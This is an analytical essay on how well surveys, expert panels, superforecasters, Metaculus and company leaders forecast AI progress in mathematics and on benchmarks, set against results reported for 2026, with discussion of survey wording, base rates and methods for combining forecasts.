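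The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), included a harder task. Given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, an AI had to "solve one without more input from humans." A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The survey had 2,778 respondents, but each judged only four of the 39 tasks, so about 250 people answered this question. The 2022 survey seems not to have asked it, since the two surveys share only the 32 tasks from 2016.

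Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. For the long-unsolved problem, that year was about 2050, 27 years after the survey and the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. For publishable theorems, it was about 2045. For machines that outperform people at every task, it was 2047, three years earlier than for the long-unsolved problem. These dates are consistent because people had not solved such problems either.

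AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median date for solving a long-unsolved problem was about 2054. That was about four years later than in the previous survey, taken little more than a year earlier. A change that small could easily come from who happened to answer. If each person again judged about a tenth of the tasks, only about 160 people judged this one.

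### Forecasts given as probabilities

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same experts about AI. In 2025 it asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the yearly chance is constant between 2030 and 2040, those answers imply a median date of about 2037.

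The experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve, or assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. A quarter of them put the probability by 2040 at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That summary calls the event "AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem" and leaves out assisting, which makes the forecasts look bolder than they were. For 2030, the top quarter gave at least 50% and the bottom quarter 10% or less. Across all the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

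Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by December 2027, an estimate he has since called "woefully off."

A question from October 2024 on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, set a stricter test. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030 and about 7% after 2069, but only 17 people had made a forecast. A shorter-range question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), drew 73 forecasters. In November 2024 they gave a median chance of 1% that AI would solve one before July 2025. As they expected, AI did not solve one by then.

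### What AI solved in 2026

By July 2026, AI had made "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics," according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Its example is the unit distance problem, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists a 30-year-old conjecture disproved on July 23, a 153-year-old one disproved on July 30, and ten results that OpenAI published on August 1. An unreleased model, Astra, produced all ten, which would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model.

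In early September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid or gas can break down after a smooth start. A week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). In late October, Todd wrote that formally validating the Navier–Stokes result could take several years. By November 27, Brune and van Erven (2026, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*) counted the problem as resolved, both with and without an outside force acting on the fluid.

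Their list also includes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

In December djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

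### How each question resolves

| Forecast | What has to happen | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 and 2024: about 2050 and 2054 | A top laboratory could get AI to solve one long-standing problem without further human input | Met in 2026 |
| LEAP's median expert: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assists | Met in September 2026 |
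| Todd: 7% by December 2027 | AI solves one | Met in September 2026 |
| Metaculus: median December 2035 | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | Still open |
| Metaculus: 1% before July 2025 | AI solves one | Did not happen |

The condition in the AI researchers' question is easier to meet than it sounds, because people may choose the list of problems and the AI has to solve only one of them. In an August comment on Understanding AI, one writer guessed that Astra had solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried, and noted that it had failed on the Millennium problems. Even a success rate that low would meet the condition. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that people had used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, but this was after the model had found the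 arguments.

The remaining question is how famous the problem has to be. If an 80-year-old Erdős problem is enough, AI met the condition by May 2026, when OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem. If it has to be a Millennium problem, AI met the condition in September, provided OpenAI's system did not need people to guide it. The Riemann hypothesis is a weaker case, because Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The survey asked when a laboratory *could* do this within a year, so the task may have been feasible as early as 2025.

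LEAP's question counts AI assistance, so human guidance does not matter. Both the Navier–Stokes and the Riemann results qualify, unless the panel waits for the Clay Institute to accept them. The Metaculus question depends on both guidance and publication. Alpöge's role probably disqualifies the Riemann proof, and the Navier–Stokes proof must still pass peer review and be published in a journal. The 17 forecasters were therefore partly predicting how long peer review would take, and their median date could still be right even though an AI solved the problem nine years earlier.

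### How surprising the results were

Measured in years, the AI researchers' error was much larger than AlQuraishi's about proteins.

| Forecast | Median wait | Actual wait | Too late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlQuraishi, 2018, from memory: most CASP targets above 90 | About 10 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| AI researchers, December 2024: a long-unsolved problem | About 30 years | Less than 2 years | About 28 years |
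| LEAP's median expert, 2025: a Millennium problem, with AI at least assisting | About 12 years | About 1 year | About 11 years |

But a median does not show what the researchers thought about the next two years, though their answers to another question give a clue. In 2023 they gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. If the chance were the same each year, with the same median, it would reach 11% by 2027, so a constant yearly chance fits their averaged curve well. Averaging tends to produce this shape because a few people who expect early success raise the curve in the first years.

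If the same holds for the mathematics question, the AI researchers' median of 2054 implied about a 4% chance of success by September 2026 and 7% by the end of 2027. LEAP's median expert gave 10% by 2027 for an easier condition. The two median dates are about 17 years apart, but the forecasts gave similar probabilities for the period in which AI solved the problem. The result was only about 1.5 times as likely under the LEAP experts' forecast as under the AI researchers'. In 2025, either group would have told someone deciding whether to prepare for a solution by 2027 that it was unlikely.

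### Whether the benchmarks gave warning

The AI researchers answered just before most of the signs of rapid progress appeared. In July 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a silver medal. In 2025 they scored 35, enough for gold, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). High school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems meant only for top human experts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. During that period, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Many of the AI researchers may have answered before they had seen what it could do.

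LEAP's experts knew all of this when they answered, and they still underestimated how fast scores would rise on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with known answers. They gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so it passed the experts' level for 2030 more than three years early.

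Todd says his own forecasts missed because he could not tell in early 2025 whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older pace, and because he often chose a number halfway between the two. AlQuraishi faced the same choice after AlphaFold 1, and he too doubted that the faster pace would last.

Todd's other reason is that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who adds two points a year expects 14% after another five years. One who doubles the odds of a correct answer every year, from 4:96 to 8:96 and so on, expects 57%. Both forecasts fit the first two scores equally well.

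Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath would not have given a date for solving a Millennium problem. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. There was still some evidence for such a gap in August 2026. According to the comment on Understanding AI, AI had solved only 3 of the 50 unsolved problems in a separate Epoch AI collection, most of them among the less interesting. OpenAI's attempts at the Millennium problems had also failed, but the Navier–Stokes solution came about a month later.

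Counts of solved problems, by contrast, could overstate recent progress. On a website that tracks problems posed by Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). But mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, and the website's listings were out of date.

In protein prediction, CASP scores began to rise six years before AlphaFold 2. In mathematics, the Navier–Stokes result came about two years and two months after AI's first Olympiad medal. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, from November 2026, describes a general feeling among mathematicians that AI's reasoning had changed abruptly eight or nine months earlier, around March. By that reckoning, people who waited for mathematicians to notice the change had about six months' warning of the Navier–Stokes result.

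### Who expected it sooner

The AI surveys went to people who had published AI papers, so probably few professional mathematicians answered them. Grace and colleagues point out that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. Predicting when AI will prove a theorem also requires some sense of how hard the theorem is. LEAP also surveyed members of the public and superforecasters, who were chosen for their measured record of accurate forecasts. Both groups gave much the same answers about the Millennium problems as LEAP's experts, so knowing more about AI seems to have made little difference on this question.

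Mathematicians do not seem to have expected it either, although the evidence is only anecdotal. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recalls that listeners took this for a joke, since it rested on two data points, and says that it now looks conservative. The listeners were right that the reasoning was weak, since computers beat the champions in 1997 and 2016, and adding the same interval again gives 2035. Szegedy's forecast was closer than the survey medians, but one good result does not make his method reliable.

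*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected mathematicians' responses to the more than 100 further solutions that OpenAI released on October 6. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction." The full hypothesis followed six weeks later. His reaction shows that he was surprised, but, as with the protein scientists, it does not show what date he would have predicted beforehand.

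Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy." Many LEAP panelists were also optimistic, with at least a quarter giving a 50% chance or better by 2030. The panel's median of 20% did not show this, much as the combined answer in Japan's 1986 survey did not show that some physicists expected better superconductors. These optimists deserve credit only in proportion to the probabilities they gave. An expert who said 50% by 2030 might have given a 15 or 20% chance by the end of 2027, about twice the median expert's figure for that date.

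### One surprise or many

The failures to foresee solutions to the 32 problems in djbinder's count must have had a common cause, and the obvious one is that AI systems became good enough at mathematics to attack all of them at once. Fewer than 32 of the top problems were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or less than one a year, so a forecaster in early 2026 would have expected less than half a problem to be resolved in six months. If the problems were unrelated, the chance of resolving 32 or more in six months at that rate would be below one in 10⁴⁵.

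This changes how to score a forecaster. Comparing the sum of the probabilities with the number of problems solved works well when the problems are unrelated, but it can make a good forecast look bad when one event decides many of them. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 5% chance that AI would reach that level within the six months and solve 32 of the 100 problems, and that otherwise nobody would solve any. The problems would then have an average chance of 1.6% each, for an expected total of 1.6. The actual total of 32 is twenty times as high, but the forecaster made only one judgment that mattered, about an event they gave a 5% chance. Even if every probability were right, the forecast total would be far too low 5% of the time and slightly too high the other 95%.

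The same applies to earlier years. An expert who predicted each January that AI would solve none of the hundred problems that year was right about all hundred in 2024, but that counts as closer to one correct forecast than to a hundred.

Some of the solutions share an idea. Roman Sauer, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, found his favorite trick, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart." If one idea helps solve two such distant problems, even the problems in a carefully varied list are not independent. Benchmarks are not independent either. Todd's two clear misses on the LEAP panel were the forecasts for FrontierMath and a programming test. Both forecasts were too low, and better reasoning raised both scores.

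Two companies produced the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, so the surprise did not depend on one laboratory. But they used similar methods, and a forecaster who underestimated one would have underestimated the other. AlphaFold 2, a large neural network from a company new to the field, belongs partly to the same family. Someone who counts Go, protein structures and dozens of theorems as separate failures of expert foresight is mostly counting one cause, the rise of deep learning, several times. In fusion, where no similar method has yet produced a power plant, experts predicted dates that were too early.

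## Whether other forecasters or methods do better

Specialists predicted dates that were too late for protein structures and for AI in mathematics, and too early for fusion. Someone who needs a date could instead ask people with a measured record of good forecasts, ask the companies that build the technology, or extend a trend. Most evidence on these alternatives comes from forecasts about AI made only a few years ahead.

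### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who are skilled mostly at predicting world events, and specialists in these subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions, the first whose outcomes were known. Superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them near the third percentile of participants.

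On AI, however, the two groups were far apart. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
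| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought each of the four results was unlikely, but the specialists gave each one two to four times the probability that the other group did. If the results were unrelated, together they would favor the specialists by about 65 to 1. But better language models caused all four, so the specialists' real advantage is probably much closer to what a single result shows.

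The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also predicted that machines would capture 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 320,000, but the machines captured only 10,000.

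In each of these cases the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A cautious forecaster does well in a tournament where most things change slowly. A forecaster who is equally cautious about an unsolved scientific problem will be right each year until it is solved, but will miss the year of the solution.

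### Who came closest on AI

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Someone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

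One of his examples is a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR records how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what LEAP, its regular panel on AI, predicted between April 20 and May 11, 2026. By METR's measure, the best AI could handle 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened.

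| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Todd says that AI reached three hours in April. METR published the result, 3 hours and 6 minutes, on May 8, while the survey was still open. AI had passed the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two forecasts with more than seven months left in the year. Todd had predicted about six hours by the end of the year.

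The second row does not fit his ranking, because the superforecasters expected 8-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, panelists twice rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters may have been the slowest in 2022 and 2025 but not since.

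The company leaders have predicted AI's abilities more accurately than its effects on the economy. Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he had been wrong about white-collar jobs (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*). According to Todd, most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment by now. Anthropic's best-known forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025, the company told the US government to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 (Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). AI has since solved many important open problems in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines.

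Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models before anyone else, which probably helps them forecast progress, but they also want investors to expect it to be fast. Fusion companies have similar inside knowledge and the same incentive, and Helion's dates have slipped. Trusting forecasts from the people who build a technology would have worked for AI since 2025, but that is only one technology during an unusually good period.

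The best short-range record belongs to a different group, the 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey around the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
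|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts covered only a year, and some respondents had already seen OpenAI's o3 raise the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Similarly, people's accuracy on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament showed no link to their views of long-term risks. A good record over one to three years is therefore little help in deciding whose date for a distant event to believe.

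### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now make such forecasts. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In February 2026 the institute published LEAP's forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By July several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events.

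The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last answered in 2024 and the AI systems face different questions, though the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (February 2026) objected to the indirect comparison and added that if enough systems try, one will eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. It also complained that the institute's blog post had called superforecasters "bullish" and left out their doubts about what such a win would mean. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists some of the same weaknesses.

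Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it settled that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions. He says the next task is to find out how quickly this success fades on other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election. The date of a scientific breakthrough decades away is also very different from the usual test question. AI forecasters do have a practical advantage here, because a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI could give a full probability distribution for when each of several hundred open problems will be solved, and people could score those forecasts over the years.

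### Extending a trend

The 2022 tournament also tested two rules that need no expertise, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. Individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. Even then, the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat the trend rule, and only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

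Forecasters need several comparable measurements to extend a trend, and those who have them can still fail to use them. Epoch AI read the reasons respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts, which were 20 points too low. Some respondents had said only that the test looked hard and had not extended the existing trend.

LEAP's answers about software tasks seem to have the same fault. The task length would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December. At that pace it would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The public's forecast for December implies 8 hours by about the end of 2027, ten years before the date it gave. Many panelists seem to have extended the trend to answer the question about December and relied on a general impression for the one about 8 hours, though they may instead have expected progress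 to slow sharply.

Forecasters can also go wrong when they follow a trend carefully. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected AI revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before. Part of their error came from using an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters predicted too high a score. They reasoned that scores climb steeply once they start to rise, and expected a result near the test's practical ceiling of about 90%, which scores did not reach that year.

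Whether forecasters guess too high or too low depends on what they are forecasting. Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so no single correction would have fixed both errors.

The method gives a date for solving a problem only if someone knows what score counts as a solution. CASP came close to providing such a score for protein structures, but FrontierMath did not provide one for the Millennium problems.

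### Counting how long problems stay open

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. For an unsolved problem, the simplest version is to assume that the median wait for a solution equals the problem's age, a rule that also fit the receding fusion dates. Protein structure prediction was about 58 years old at the end of 2018, so this rule would have put the median solution date in 2076, with a 3% chance of a solution by the end of 2020.

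| Method, at the end of 2018 | What it needs | Date for protein structures |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the CASP scores | Comparable scores from several rounds | 2022 to 2026 |
| A specialist's judgment (AlQuraishi, from memory) | Someone who knows the field well | Late 2020s |
| The problem's age | The year in which people took it up | About 2076 |

All three dates were too late, and the method that used the most data came closest. Ranking the methods would have been harder in 2012, because the CASP scores were flat and gave no date, while the problem's age gave 2064.

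The rule makes the opposite error with a young problem that turns out to be hard, as fusion power did.

A whole list of similar problems gives a better base rate. On djbinder's list of 100 open problems in mathematics, mathematicians resolved less than one a year from 1992 to 2025, which implies a median wait of about 70 years or more. That rate measured only how fast people solve such problems, so it could not be used to predict when machines would start solving them too.

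The forecast also depends on which list of problems the rate comes from. Problems become famous partly by staying unsolved, so a rate based on famous problems is too low for a new conjecture, which someone may settle within a year. Protein structure prediction could go on a list of old problems in biology, of problems with a regular public contest, or of problems that large technology companies have taken up, and each list would give a different predicted date.

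### Asking for a year or for a probability

When forecasters have no trend or suitable list to work from, expert judgment may be their only option, and experts' answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought this had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

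The median respondent in the first half of the sample gave 20 years for a 50% chance. The median respondent in the second half gave only a 30% chance within 20 years, and a 50% chance within 40. These raw answers appear in Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Since the survey assigned people to the two halves at random, the difference comes from the form of the question. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The usually quoted date of 2047 is a compromise between an estimate of 17 years from one form and 34 years from the other.

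Wording made an even larger difference. Another group of respondents, asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, gave a date of 2116. That was about 70 years later than the date for tasks, although an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the task question told people to assume that no disaster would interrupt science, but that seems unlikely to explain a 70-year gap.

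The task date also moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The question forms were the same, so they cannot explain the change. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have given researchers good reason to revise their views. But the dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The researchers had apparently changed their minds much more about the end point than about the steps toward it.

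The narrower forecasts may deserve more trust. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones about seven years later and judged the experts' predictions "just right" overall. AI has since begun to prove research-level theorems, which those experts had not expected until about 2059.

Who responds to a survey affects its forecasts less than how the questions are asked. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected machines to outperform people 11 years earlier than other respondents did. If everyone had responded, the forecast date would therefore probably have been slightly earlier. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

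### Combining the answers

Survey researchers also have to combine hundreds of answers into one date. Suppose five experts give a 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90% chance of success by 2040. The average is about 22% and the median is 5%. AI Impacts uses the average, which a few extreme answers can shift. The median is largely unaffected by them and produces a more confident forecast.

Adamczewski tried the median and also merged the task and occupation questions because he thought they described nearly the same event. His figure for occupations is 2110, while the published one is 2116, because of small differences in calculation.

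| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

All three rows use the same survey. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better method and chose it mainly for convenience. He is more confident that reports should show how much experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

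A third method averages the odds from n experts by multiplying them and taking the nth root, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the result is 3.2%. If the second says 0.1% instead, the result falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. The extra weight makes sense if the second expert can tell one chance in a thousand from one in a hundred. The method failed on the AI Impacts data because many people's fitted curves were practically at zero or 100%, and a single zero makes the combined forecast zero.

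Dates can also shift when a summary drops a condition. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute summarized this as a median forecast of 2050. Without the assumption, the chance is only 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065 (three-quarters of 80%), so it reaches 50% around 2057. Japan's 2014 survey had the same problem, since people who answered "never" had no effect on the published date.

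### A share of votes reported as a probability

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the survey question, which asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", but LEAP's first report, in 2025, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

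The share of a panel expected to call progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability that it will be rapid. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The two figures match if every panelist is sure to judge correctly whether progress is rapid. But then the share would be either zero or 100%, and 23% would be an average of those two outcomes rather than a result anyone expected to see.

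titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, gives an example for a related question, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. Take someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and who thinks the panel would call it rapid 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it did not. The answer should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. It is unclear how many panelists noticed which question they were answering. The full text ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to having misread it.

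The institute corrected the report but defended the question, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, while anyone can count votes and score the forecasts against them. It also said that its main findings rested on other evidence as well. The defense is reasonable, but most readers wanted to know what the experts believed, and the question did not reveal that. titotal suggests asking each expert two separate questions, one about how likely they think rapid progress is and one about how they expect the panel to vote.
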